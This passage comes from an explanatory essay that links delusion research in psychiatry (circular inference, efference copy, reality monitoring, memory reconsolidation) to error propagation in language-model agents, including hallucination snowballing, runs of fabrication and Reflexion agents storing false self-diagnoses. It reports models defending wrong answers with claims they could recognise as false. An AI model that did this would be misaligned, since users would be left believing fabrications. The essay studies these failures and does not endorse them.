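One possible answer is that people over-count only some kinds of evidence. In *Taking others into account* (2021), 35 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 40 controls guessed the colour of the next marble from a jar. Each participant saw a sample from the jar, plus the guesses and stated confidence of four other people who had each seen a different sample. Circular inference again fit the data best. The patients over-counted their own sample and gave too little weight to what the others reported. The widow tasted the tea herself, but she learned about the blood test and her daughter's good health through other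 people. If she weighs evidence as these patients did, she will keep giving more weight to the taste of the tea.

This second experiment didn't reproduce the division of symptoms. Over-counting of direct experience was associated with most negative symptoms as well as most psychotic ones. Both studies found that patients over-count direct experience and that this is associated with psychotic symptoms.

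Angeletos Chrysaitis, Jardri and colleagues (2021), in *No increased circular inference in adults with high levels of autistic traits*, gave an online version of the fishing task to 176 people from outside psychiatric clinics, 21 of whom reported an autism diagnosis. The participants over-counted evidence, but the strength of their loops was unrelated to autistic traits or proneness to delusional ideas. Few of them had many delusional ideas, so the study could easily have missed a link with those. The model that fitted best was a simpler one, in which each source repeats without contaminating the other. When the researchers reanalysed the 2017 data, the model with contamination fitted best mainly among the patients.

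Over-counting may also have a simpler explanation. The lakes always appear after the baskets, so a person who favours recent information would seem to over-count the fish. A participant who notices only which basket is larger, and not by how much, would seem to over-count the prior. The loop strengths are also less certain than the weights. When Angeletos Chrysaitis and colleagues simulated participants with known settings, their method recovered the weights very well (correlations above 0.9) but the loop strengths only moderately (0.54 to 0.71). In the fishing task, the loop strengths are also inferred from clicks on a scale, not from signals in the brain.

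### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Circular inference concerns messages inside one brain. *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference* contrasts it with a loop between two agents who influence each other. An AI agent that rereads its own context falls between these two cases, because its message leaves the model as text and comes back as input.

Self-conditioning is the effect of a model's earlier outputs on its later ones. In 2023, Muru Zhang and colleagues described a version of it that they called "hallucination snowballing". A model would give a wrong answer early and then support it with statements that it could identify as false when they were presented separately.

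In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied self-conditioning with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tried got the first step right, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

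Long tasks are hard even for a model whose accuracy stays constant. If it has a probability $p$ of getting each step right, its chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$. At 99% per step, that falls to one half after about 69 steps. But in the experiment, the models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the context or the growing number of their own mistakes in it.

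To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Any loss with an error-free history must come from length, and any further loss must come from the planted errors. They found both kinds of loss, and the models did worse as more errors were planted.

A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The falling scores therefore show that the models made new mistakes after reading a history full of old ones, rather than just carrying one bad sum forward.

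When the history contained no errors, larger models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate even at turn 100. Errors planted in the history still made them less accurate.

Writing out reasoning before answering made a much bigger difference. Qwen3 models have a mode for this, which they learned through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. With this mode on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step didn't have this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. They also note that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, and that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier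 history helped ordinary models too, while asking them to check their own answers helped less.

### When one fabrication follows another

Researchers planted the errors in the running-total task. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied errors that models made themselves while writing long answers to factual prompts. Claude, a separate model, searched the web to check each claim. Here, a fabrication is a claim for which Claude found no support.

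Chakrabarti compared each model with a stronger one, called the oracle, though it can also be wrong. For each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) $x$, the disagreement is

$$\delta(x) = \ln p_M(x) - \ln p_O(x)$$

where $p_M$ is the probability that the model gives the token and $p_O$ is the probability that the oracle gives it. The average squared disagreement, over the tokens the model might write, splits into two parts:

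$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \underbrace{\left(\mathbb{E}[\delta]\right)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\delta]}_{\text{risk}}$$

Bias is the average disagreement, and risk is how widely the disagreement varies across candidate tokens. Suppose a model is about to name someone's birthplace. It gives the right town 90% and a wrong town 10%, while the oracle gives them 99% and 1%. The squared bias is only 0.02 because the two nearly agree on average, but the risk is 0.52. One time in ten, the model writes a name to which the oracle gives only 1%, and then continues from that name because it is now in the context. Risk made up 31% of the total for the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 49% for the one with 14 billion, because bias shrank faster than risk.

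If fabrications lead to more fabrications, they should come in runs. They would also come in runs if some topics were harder than others, so Chakrabarti looked at responses that contained both supported claims and fabrications.

| Qwen3 model size | Fabrication rate after a supported claim | Fabrication rate after a fabrication | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
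| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The relative risk climbs steadily with model size, but from 1.7 billion parameters up, the gap between the two rates stays at 20 or 21 percentage points. The ratio rises in those models because the larger ones fabricate less after a supported claim. The paper's title calls for similar caution. On one benchmark, the fabrication rate of the 32-billion-parameter model rose from about 11% at the start of a response to about 28% at the end, while the smallest model's rate rose from about 63% to 72%. The larger model's rate rose more but was still far lower at the end.

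A model can fabricate several claims in a row without one fabrication causing the next. Adjacent claims are often about the same obscure detail, and a model that lacks accurate information about that detail may get each claim wrong independently.

Chakrabarti therefore ran a causal test. The oracle ran alongside the model and flagged places where the model underrated a token that the oracle was confident of. Around each place, Chakrabarti altered the model's probabilities for a couple of tokens in a way that reduced risk but left the average disagreement unchanged. This cut fabrications in the rest of the response by 35 to 74% across six models from three families. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the rate fell from 35% to 13%. Increasing the risk gave no such benefit in the four Qwen3 and OLMo models, so it is less likely that the improvement came simply from disturbing the probabilities.

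The test is good evidence that risk causes fabrications. It is weaker evidence that one fabrication causes another, because the intervention continued through the rest of the response and may have prevented each fabrication separately. Chakrabarti also picked the best setting for each model afterwards, and the Qwen3 and OLMo results each come from only about 20 responses. The method needs a larger model at every step, so Chakrabarti treats the reduction as an upper limit on what a practical method could achieve.

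A narrower version changed only the words between one fabrication and the next claim, and prevented 21 to 60% of the second fabrications. But it used only cases where the second claim had been false, so some of those claims would probably have come out true after any change to the wording. In the 8-billion-parameter model, half of the claims after a fabrication were supported even without the intervention, which prevented 33 to 39% of the second fabrications.

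### Uncertainty that fades too soon

Many methods for detecting hallucinations look for signs that the model is unsure. Chakrabarti measured a model's uncertainty by how widely it spreads its probability over the next token, and found that uncertainty jumps at the start of a first fabrication, then loses half of that jump within one token. The risk of further errors takes three to five tokens to fall by half, so for a few words the model looks confident again although its next choices are still unusually likely to be wrong. In the 8-billion-parameter model, both measures then settle about a tenth above where they started.

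Chakrabarti also tested semantic entropy, a detector that samples many answers to the same prompt and measures how much they disagree in meaning, because fabrications are expected to vary from one attempt to the next. Its scores were 28 to 34% lower for fabrications that directly followed another than for those that began a run. Fabrications that followed another were also nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858), so the detector was weaker on the more common kind.

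Chakrabarti argues that any detector based only on the model's own probabilities cannot measure risk. In one sense this is true by definition, because calculating risk requires a second model. But such a detector could still measure something correlated with risk, so the semantic entropy result is the more informative part of the argument.

That result has another possible explanation. The detector compared each claim with fresh answers to the original prompt. Suppose a model invents a prize and then invents the year someone won it. The fresh answers probably don't mention the prize, so none of them contradicts the year, and the score would be low even if the model had been quite unsure of the year when it wrote it.

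### Double counting, or continuing a bad text?

Self-conditioning could be double counting, in which the model treats its own earlier claim as further evidence for that claim. It could also be a matter of style, since the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues favour the second explanation. They compare it to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its context, except that here the examples are the model's own mistakes.

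The running-total experiment fits continuation much better than double counting. A wrong total on turn 40 is no evidence about the number that belongs to the word on turn 100, so counting it repeatedly wouldn't support the new mistake. The planted errors are, however, evidence of what sort of answers this text contains.

Chakrabarti's results are harder to interpret. An invented prize could lead to an invented year because the text now looks like the work of someone who makes things up. But the model could also have treated the prize as real and counted it only once, since one false premise is enough to produce many false conclusions. The fading uncertainty doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model may become more confident after accepting a claim or just because the next few words are easy to predict.

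Double counting makes a more specific prediction than either of these. An agent's confidence in a claim should grow with each repetition, even if the context makes clear that all the copies come from one note. An experimenter could test this by giving an agent the time zone note once, then ten times with its single origin marked, and then as ten reports from different engineers. An agent that weighs evidence properly should be about equally confident in the first two cases and much more confident in the third. If the ten marked copies raised confidence nearly as much as the ten engineers' reports, the error would closely resemble circular inference. The running-total experiment did not test this, because it varied the proportion of wrong answers.

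Deleting a model's earlier reasoning is loosely similar to inhibition in the brain theory. Inhibition is supposed to cancel only the redundant part of a returning signal, while deletion removes the useful parts too. Deletion still prevents the model from rereading that reasoning as if it were new.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the strongest current agents. Chakrabarti studied only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, with thinking turned off, on factual writing in English. Sinha and colleagues tested much larger models with planted errors, but their evidence that thinking removes the effect comes from the Qwen3 family. They tested GPT-5 and other closed models only on how many steps each could complete in a single reply, with no earlier mistakes to read. However, they report self-conditioning in three agent benchmarks, including ALFWorld, the household simulation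 in which Reflexion's agent imagined a lamp.

Agents that reason before they act may well be less prone to copying their own mistakes than the ordinary models in these experiments. But the running-total task made earlier answers unusually easy to ignore, because the dictionary and all the earlier words were still in the context and a thinking model could recompute the total from the beginning. An agent that reads "Cause: time zone setting" in a later session may no longer have the error log it would need to work out the cause again.

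## Mistaking one's own output for an observation

An agent that counts the same note ten times becomes too confident, and even counting it once is a mistake if the note records only a guess. If the agent guessed on Monday that the time zone setting was to blame, its note is not evidence about the server, but the agent may later read it as something it found out. People face a similar problem. The brain has to distinguish sensations it causes from those that come from outside, and memories of real events from memories of things it only imagined.

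### How the brain predicts its own effects

When a person moves their eyes, the image slides across the retina just as it would if the room had moved, so the retina's signal alone doesn't show which happened. Frith (2005), in *The neural basis of hallucinations and delusions*, explains that when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, the efference copy, towards the areas that process sensation. The brain uses this copy to predict what the movement will feel like. If the actual sensation matches the prediction, the brain damps its response and treats the sensation as its own doing. A sensation that doesn't match stands out and seems to come from outside. This is a common explanation of why people can't tickle themselves.

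The prediction covers the content of the sensation as well as its timing. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) describes experiments in which people say "ah" and hear themselves through headphones. Their auditory cortex responds less than when they listen to a recording of the same sound later, or when the experimenters distort their voice as they speak.

Many researchers think that a fault in this system produces delusions of control, in which a person believes that an outside force is moving their body. One patient quoted by Frith said, "my fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them". If the brain fails to predict the feeling of a movement, the person may feel as if someone else caused it.

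*Evidence for Sensory Prediction Deficits in Schizophrenia* (Shergill et al., 2005) measured the damping in 20 patients with schizophrenia and 20 healthy volunteers. A motor pressed on each participant's left index finger, and the participant then tried to reproduce the force. In one condition, participants pressed on the finger directly with their other hand. In the other, they used a joystick to control the motor, an unusual arrangement for which the brain doesn't seem to make the prediction.

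People usually press too hard in the direct condition because the damping makes their own push feel weaker than it is. The excess made up 43.5% of the force applied by healthy volunteers, but only 27.5% of that applied by patients (p < 0.04). For a target of 10 units, the volunteers would press with about 17.7 units and the patients with about 13.8. With the joystick, both groups were much more accurate and did not differ significantly.

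The patients were therefore better at the direct task, which is hard to explain by poor attention or motivation. All but one took antipsychotic medication, though the dose didn't correlate with the amount of damping. The study didn't select patients for delusions of control, but Frith cites another that tested patients who currently had them, and they rated their own touch as just as intense as someone else's. Something other than the efference copy could also be the cause. *Schizophrenia and disordered sensorimotor control*, a 2026 review, describes a proposal that the brain assigns too much precision to sensory information, which makes self-produced sensations harder to tell apart from other sensations.

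### Hearing voices

The same theory is one possible explanation for why people hear voices. If the widow hears her neighbour whispering in an empty flat, the whisper may be her own inner speech, which her brain has failed to predict.

Whitford, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, asked participants to imagine saying "ba" or "bi" exactly when one of these syllables played in their headphones. They measured the N1, an early electrical brain response that is larger for louder sounds. In 43 healthy controls, the N1 was smaller when the imagined syllable matched the real one than when they only listened (an effect of 0.38 standard deviations). In 55 patients who currently heard voices, the N1 was larger when the syllables matched (0.41 standard deviations).

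Whitford and colleagues expected the 44 patients who didn't currently hear voices to resemble the controls, but a matching syllable made no significant difference to their N1. Across all the patients, the size of the effect correlated only weakly with how severe their voices were (ρ = −0.22). A lack of damping may therefore be a feature of schizophrenia in general, with the reversed effect more specific to voices. However, *Corollary discharge and efference copy mechanisms in schizophrenia and controls* (2025) found damping in 27 patients who triggered tones by pressing a button, so even the general claim has exceptions.

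It is harder for the theory to explain whose voice the person hears. *Mechanisms of Auditory Verbal Hallucination in Schizophrenia* (2013) points out that someone who fails to recognise their own inner speech should hear their own voice, as if from a recording. Voices in schizophrenia typically don't sound like this. The paper suggests that the person may be imagining someone else's voice without recognising that they are imagining it.

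### An odd experience is not yet a delusion

Frith doesn't think a failed prediction is enough to produce a delusion of control. Some people with brain damage develop an anarchic hand, which grabs doorknobs or scribbles with a pencil against their will. They typically say that something is wrong with the hand, not that someone else is controlling it. Patients with damage to the parietal lobe can have trouble predicting their movements and recognising their own actions on a screen, but they don't report delusions of control either. People who do have these delusions usually make the movements they intended.

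Frith suggests that these patients also have an exaggerated sense that somebody is acting. When people press a button that causes a tone, they perceive the press and the tone as closer together in time than they were. The same happens when they watch another person press the button, but not when a machine does it. Preliminary results suggested that the effect is stronger in people with schizophrenia. A patient might then feel strongly that someone is moving their arm, feel that they aren't moving it themselves, and conclude that another person is moving it.

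A two-factor theorist would instead add a fault in how the patient evaluates beliefs. On either account, the failed prediction explains at most where the idea came from, not why the patient accepts it and keeps it.

### Remembering where something came from

An efference copy helps during an action. A week later, the widow may remember her neighbour standing in her kitchen and have to work out whether she saw him there or only pictured it. Psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye called this "reality monitoring".

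According to the theory that grew out of their work, memories have no labels showing their source. People infer the source from what the memory is like, as Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) explain in *Monitoring what is real*. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and surroundings, while those of imagined events contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. The inference fails when an imagined event is rich in sensory detail. In one earlier experiment, people who imagined words in another speaker's voice were more likely to claim later that they had heard that speaker say them. People can also check a memory against outside evidence, such as a train ticket.

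Garrison and colleagues showed or played familiar word pairs, such as "Laurel and Hardy", to 45 healthy adults. Sometimes the participants got only "Laurel and" and had to imagine the rest. When they later misremembered the source of a word, they more often said they had perceived a word they had imagined than the reverse. Other studies have also found this externalising bias in healthy people. One explanation is that people expect to remember having thought of something, so if they don't remember the effort, they attribute the word to somebody else.

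The bias seems to be stronger in psychosis. *Reality monitoring across disorders of reality* (2026), a review, found that clinical psychosis was robustly associated with poorer reality monitoring and an externalising bias, but that results were mixed for people with milder or no symptoms. *Testing continuum models of psychosis* (2017) found no extra bias in healthy people prone to hearing voices. *Is it inside my head?* (2026) found no extra bias in patients with schizophrenia either, perhaps because their symptoms were relatively mild. These tests use neutral words learned a few minutes earlier, so they don't show how someone comes to misremember a frightening thought about a neighbour.

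### The prize or the frog

An agent can draw a false conclusion from its own action even if its record of who did what is perfect. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a game in which one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from many rounds of the expert's play but never sees what the expert was told.

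Let $\Theta$ be the box with the prize, $A$ the box that someone opens, and $O$ the result, which is $+1$ for the prize and $-1$ for the frog. Because the expert never picks the wrong box, the expert opens box 1 with probability $P(A=1 \mid \Theta=1) = 1$ when the prize is there and $P(A=1 \mid \Theta=2) = 0$ when it isn't. The same holds for box 2 with the box numbers swapped.

Before the expert acts, the model can only predict that each box is equally likely:

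$$P(a) = \sum_\theta P(a\mid\theta)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac12$$

If the expert then opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\Theta=1 \mid A=1) = \frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12 + 0\times\frac12} = 1$$

The model is now certain that the prize is in box 1, and it is right, because the expert knew.

Now the model takes the expert's place. It follows its own prediction of what the expert would do, which amounts to tossing a coin, and picks box 1. If it updates on this choice as it did on the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, although the real chance is one half. It would have made the same error if it had picked box 2.

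To correct the mistake, the model has to treat its choice as an intervention, an action that it sets itself instead of one that the usual process produced. Ortega and colleagues write this as $\text{do}(a)$. The probability of the choice no longer depends on where the prize is, so $P(a\mid\theta)$ becomes some $Q(a)$ that is the same for both boxes and cancels:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a)) = \frac{Q(a)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} Q(a)\,P(\theta')} = P(\theta) = \tfrac12$$

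The predicted chance of a prize then comes out correctly:

$$P(O=+1 \mid \text{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(O=+1\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta) = 1\times\tfrac12 + 0\times\tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

The agent can still learn from what it finds in the box, but it learns nothing from having picked it.

### A belief that survives losing

With only one choice, the error would end when the box opened. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a longer game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert is less reliable in this game, picking the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model imitates the expert for twenty rounds without knowing which machine is best.

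Suppose the agent plays machine 3. An expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best machine as if another machine were. An agent that counts its own choice as evidence therefore multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by six. If the machine doesn't pay, that result should divide the odds by three, which leaves them twice as high as they were before the agent played.

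| Result of playing a machine | Change in its odds if the choice counts as evidence | Change if the choice is an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| It pays | × 18 | × 3 |
| It doesn't pay | × 2 | × ⅓ |

In one simulated run, the agent that counted its own choices as evidence played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times. In another run it settled on a different wrong machine, and in a third it found the best one. The agent that treated its choices as interventions ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three of its runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows how a false belief can grow while the evidence goes against it. Ortega and colleagues use "delusion" for any false inference of this kind, even a momentary one, though the run on machine 3 is much closer to the clinical meaning.

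### When the error disappears

The error requires a hidden common cause. In the box game, the location of the prize determines both which box the expert opens and what is inside it, so the expert's choice is informative. The agent's own choice doesn't depend on where the prize is, but the model learned only from experts, whose choices always did.

If the agent can see where the prize is, its choice adds no information about the location, and both calculations give the same answer. The error also becomes small when the observations reveal the hidden fact, for example if the frog croaks. Sometimes, though, a choice is evidence. If someone put the prize in whichever box the agent picked, the agent would be right to expect the prize there. Similarly, an agent that decides to name a file "report" can rely on its own sentence for the file's name.

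In text, the hidden cause is often whatever the writer knew. Suppose engineers usually write "Cause: time zone setting" only after checking the server. A model that learned from their reports could rightly treat that sentence as evidence that the time zone was at fault. But if the model writes the same sentence as a guess, nobody has checked the server, even though the words look the same. Ortega and colleagues describe an imaginary fast-food chatbot that says there are cheeseburgers on the menu and then treats its own sentence as information about the menu.

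They compare the intervention to an efference copy, since both keep an agent's own actions from being mistaken for outside events. The errors themselves are less alike. A patient with a delusion of control is wrong about who caused the movement. The agent in the box game may accurately record that it picked the box and still draw the conclusion that would be justified only if an expert had picked it.

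### Training an agent not to learn from its guesses

Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train an agent to distinguish its own actions from observations. At each step, the agent predicts what the expert would do and draws its own action from that prediction. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals the action it would have taken, and training raises the probability the agent gives that action. This is counterfactual teaching, because the game continues from the agent's action, not the expert's. For observations, the agent learns to predict what actually happens, which is factual teaching.

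In the box game, an agent in training opens box 1 in about half the rounds and finds the prize in about half of those. Its choices don't predict the result, so it learns to expect the prize with a probability of one half. Ortega and colleagues prove that, with enough training and a flexible enough model, this method produces the same predictions as the intervention formula.

The method needs an expert who can respond to situations the agent creates. Recorded demonstrations, including ordinary web text, aren't enough because they don't show what the same expert, with the same knowledge, would have done after a different choice. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem. Models that also learn from the results of their own attempts, through reinforcement learning, may partly avoid it. This might help explain why the thinking models in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task ignored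 planted errors, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

### Do language models recognise their own words?

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted the word-pair test for six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In some trials the user gave both words and the model copied the second. In others the user gave only the first word and the model made up the second. The model then had to say whether the second word came from the user or from itself. Because the model wrote the word in both cases, it had to check whether the user had also written it.

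When the question came straight away, every model recognised all of its own words. They did less well with the user's words, mainly because they had sometimes copied the word wrongly. The perfect score isn't very impressive, because the word was still nearby in the context and a model that always answered "mine" would also have got 100%.

In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. In some runs, the model received feedback after each response on whether it was correct.

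| Accuracy after the delay | Model's own words | User's words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models identified their own words less accurately than chance. This resembles the externalising bias in people, and Ranjan and colleagues interpret it using Johnson and Raye's theory. But most of the models could barely tell their own words from the user's, so much of the shortfall probably comes from a tendency to answer "external". One Gemma model attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs.

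Feedback closed the gap but left the average almost unchanged. It mostly made the models answer "mine" more often, whether or not that was true. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 was much better than the others at telling the sources apart, and it improved slightly with feedback on the shorter list, but it then tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model began to give systematically reversed answers. Feedback also multiplied the odds of copying a word wrongly by 3.7. The feedback messages indicated only whether a response was correct, not why, and they lengthened the conversation.

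These results provide little evidence about the strongest current agents. All six models are mid-sized by current standards, and two are lower-precision versions of the others. Ranjan and colleagues also left the context length at the software's default settings. If a default was too short, some of the word pairs may have dropped out of the context before the test, leaving the model to guess. That can't explain all the results, since Llama 3.3 did fairly well.

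Stronger models have shown some ability to recognise their own text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models could, more often than chance, distinguish their own earlier output from text that researchers had inserted, though they sometimes relied on superficial cues such as style. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models recognise and react to their own output after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Neither result shows that a model gives its own guesses the right weight.

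### Do role labels work like an efference copy?

Chat software labels each message with its writer's role, such as user or assistant. According to Johnson and Raye's theory, human memory has no such explicit source label. Many models also seem to represent the distinction internally. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) identified an internal signal that marks a model's own messages and doesn't depend only on the formatting. Inserting the signal into a user's message made models attribute the message to themselves. Twelve of the 25 models in the study lacked such a signal.

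A role label is only a partial substitute for an efference copy. The surrounding software adds it, so it can be wrong, as when a developer writes words into the assistant's turn. It also contains no prediction of what the model was going to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes something closer to an efference copy. Researchers forced a random word into a reply by Claude, Anthropic's model, and then asked Claude whether it had meant to say the word. Claude usually said it was an accident. It was more likely to accept the word as intended if the researchers had planted a representation of the word in its internal activity before the word appeared. Planting the representation after the word had less effect, so the model seems to compare the word with some trace of what it was about to say.

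Even a correct label doesn't show how the writer knew something. An assistant's message can contain a line copied from an error log next to a guess about what the line means, and both have the same label. The label alone may also have little effect on how much a model trusts a text. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found that models rated the same text only about 0.1 points more reliable, on a seven-point scale, when it was labeled as their own.

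The label can disappear altogether when the agent saves a note. If the agent later opens its notes file with a tool, the text typically comes back as a tool result, in the same form as a server log, so the agent receives its own guess the way it normally receives observations. A summary can have a similar effect, for example by turning "the user suspects the time zone" and "I tested the time zone" into the same sentence.

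Treating every old note as an intervention would not solve this. In Ortega and colleagues' formula, an agent can ignore its past actions because it still has all its past observations. Once the error log is gone, a note recording a real test is the only remaining evidence of that test, and the agent should count it once.

Suppose half of an agent's notes of the form "Cause: X" come from tests and are right 90% of the time, and the other half are guesses that are right 50% of the time. If the notes don't say which is which, the agent can do no better than assume each has a 70% chance of being right. It will then be too confident in the guesses and not confident enough in the test results. Saving the source with each note would let the agent tell them apart, provided it used that information.

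## False conclusions stored in memory

An agent that has lost the source of a note may go on using the note for weeks. People can also keep relying on a memory after forgetting its source. In people, the brain stores a memory again after recalling it, possibly in a stronger form, a process psychologists call reconsolidation. Corlett, Cambridge and colleagues (2013), in *Ketamine Effects on Memory Reconsolidation Favor a Learning Model of Delusions*, use reconsolidation to explain why delusions last. On their account, a delusion comes back to mind whenever the person needs to explain something odd, and each recall strengthens it.

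Reconsolidation competes with another process, extinction. If a tone has always come before a loud noise and then keeps coming without one, the fear of the tone fades. The old association survives but competes with a new one in which the tone is harmless. Which process occurs may depend on how clearly the old expectation fails. *Delusions and prediction error* describes a study of fear memories in crabs in which clear disconfirmation led to extinction, while a reminder without disconfirmation strengthened the memory.

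Suppose a widow believes her neighbour is poisoning her tea. If her daughter says, "Nobody is poisoning you," this reminds her of the poison without giving her any new evidence about the tea. According to Corlett and colleagues, faulty prediction errors can also remind her of it, even when nobody mentions it. A harmless noise on the stairs seems to need an explanation, so she thinks of the neighbour, and her brain stores the belief again.

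### A reminder under ketamine

Corlett and colleagues tested the idea on 18 healthy volunteers. On the first day, participants learned that a loud noise usually followed one picture of a spider and never followed another. On the second day, they received ketamine or a placebo and saw the first picture once, without the noise. On the third day, they saw both pictures many times without the noise while the researchers measured how much they sweated. Everyone did this twice with different pictures, once on ketamine and once on the placebo.

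On the third day, participants reacted more strongly to the picture they had seen under ketamine. The effect was larger in people who had more psychosis-like experiences on the drug. A second experiment used fruit juice instead of noise to check that ketamine hadn't simply made the picture unpleasant. It partly replicated the result in eight people.

No participants received ketamine without a reminder, so the experiment can't show that the reminder mattered. Ketamine might instead have made the fear harder to extinguish. *The effect of ketamine on the consolidation and extinction of contextual fear memory* found that the drug weakened extinction in rats but didn't change how they first stored the memory. Lincoln and colleagues also cite evidence that people with delusions are worse at remembering what they learned during extinction. A delusion could therefore last because the competing memory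 is weak, even if recalling the delusion doesn't strengthen it.

### When does recall strengthen a memory?

Nobody has settled what determines whether retrieving a memory leads to reconsolidation or extinction, and this is the main objection to the account. Ferrara, Kwapis and Trask (2023), in *Memory retrieval, reconsolidation, and extinction*, associate extinction with many presentations of a cue and reconsolidation with a few. *How Fear Memory is Updated* finds that results differ between experimental methods and brain areas. Unless researchers fix a rule in advance, the account can fit any outcome. For example, they could call it reconsolidation if arguing with the widow makes her more certain, or extinction if it makes her less certain.

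Some of the human evidence has also failed to replicate. *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning* reports one failure and lists several others, including seven experiments that could not reproduce a well-known finding. Most of the supporting results concern learned fear, while a delusion is a belief that a person can state. *Is Reconsolidation a General Property of Memory?* calls the evidence for memories that people can state controversial. In one study it cites, a drug given after recall removed people's startle response, but they still expected the unpleasant event as much as before. The widow's belief seems more like that expectation than the startle response.

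Recall may also strengthen a belief through a simpler mechanism. People tend to find a statement more believable if they have judged it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Corlett and colleagues note that patients with delusions are more prone to this effect, particularly for statements related to their delusions.

### Four steps for a false note

Reading a file doesn't change it. An agent can load the same note a thousand times and the last copy will be identical to the first, so reconsolidation has no direct counterpart here. The closest thing to it is an agent that reads a note and then writes a new version. For a false conclusion to affect what an agent does later, it has to get through four steps:

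1. **Written.** The agent draws a false conclusion and saves it.
2. **Kept.** The conclusion survives when the agent edits or summarises its memory.
3. **Retrieved.** The software puts the conclusion back into the context.
4. **Obeyed.** The agent acts on it, even if it now sees evidence to the contrary.

A failed task doesn't show which step went wrong. *HaluMem* (2025), a test of systems that remember long conversations, therefore measures errors separately at three stages, when a system extracts memories, updates them and uses them to answer questions. It finds that errors accumulate from one stage to the next. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, adds that agents tend to assume what they have stored is accurate.

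### Written: the mug and the tomato

Dixit and colleagues studied the writing step using old logs of Reflexion agents. The agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and had up to 15 trials at each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the simulator repeated the correct task at the start of each trial.

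Dixit and colleagues describe a stored self-diagnosis as a memory confabulation only if the agent also keeps acting on it despite contrary evidence about the task. To count cases, they use a much simpler test, which counts a reflection as confabulated if it doesn't mention the object the task is about. They acknowledge that this misses reflections that name the right object but misdiagnose the failure. It can also flag harmless reflections, such as "I should have opened the drawers first", which may be good advice.

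Their second measure, the Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR), is the share of reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one:

$$\text{RRR} = \frac{\left|\{r_i : i \ge 1,\ \exists\, j < i,\ \text{sim}(r_i, r_j) \ge 0.85\}\right|}{|M| - 1}$$

Here $r_i$ is a reflection (numbered from 0), $|M|$ is the number of reflections in memory, and sim measures how similar two texts are, character by character. If an agent writes five reflections and two of the last four nearly match earlier ones, the RRR is 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call a memory "frozen" if it has an RRR of 0.5 or higher. The RRR measures only repetition, so an agent that kept repeating a correct diagnosis would also have a frozen memory.

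Of the 50 tasks in which the agent wrote at least one reflection, 16 had frozen memories. Those tasks took an average of 7.6 trials, compared with 1.5 for the others. Their memories contained 121 reflections, none of which mentioned the right object. One would also expect a count of zero if some logs had been paired with the wrong task names. Comparing each reflection with the task description in its own transcript would show whether this happened.

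Dixit and colleagues blame the feedback in ALFWorld, which indicated only that the agent had failed, so the agent had to invent a reason. In WebShop, a shopping simulation with similarly little feedback, 55 of 67 memories froze. On the HumanEval programming problems, where tests identify the failing case, only 4 of 23 did. The explanation is plausible, though shopping and programming differ in many other ways.

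### Did the notes cause the failures?

Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks again, wiping the memory before every trial and allowing ten trials per task. They did this to check whether frozen memories were just common in hard tasks, since an agent that keeps failing has more chances to repeat itself. The agent solved two of the tasks on the first trial. With its memory, it had needed seven and eight trials for those two, which is good evidence that the notes were hindering it.

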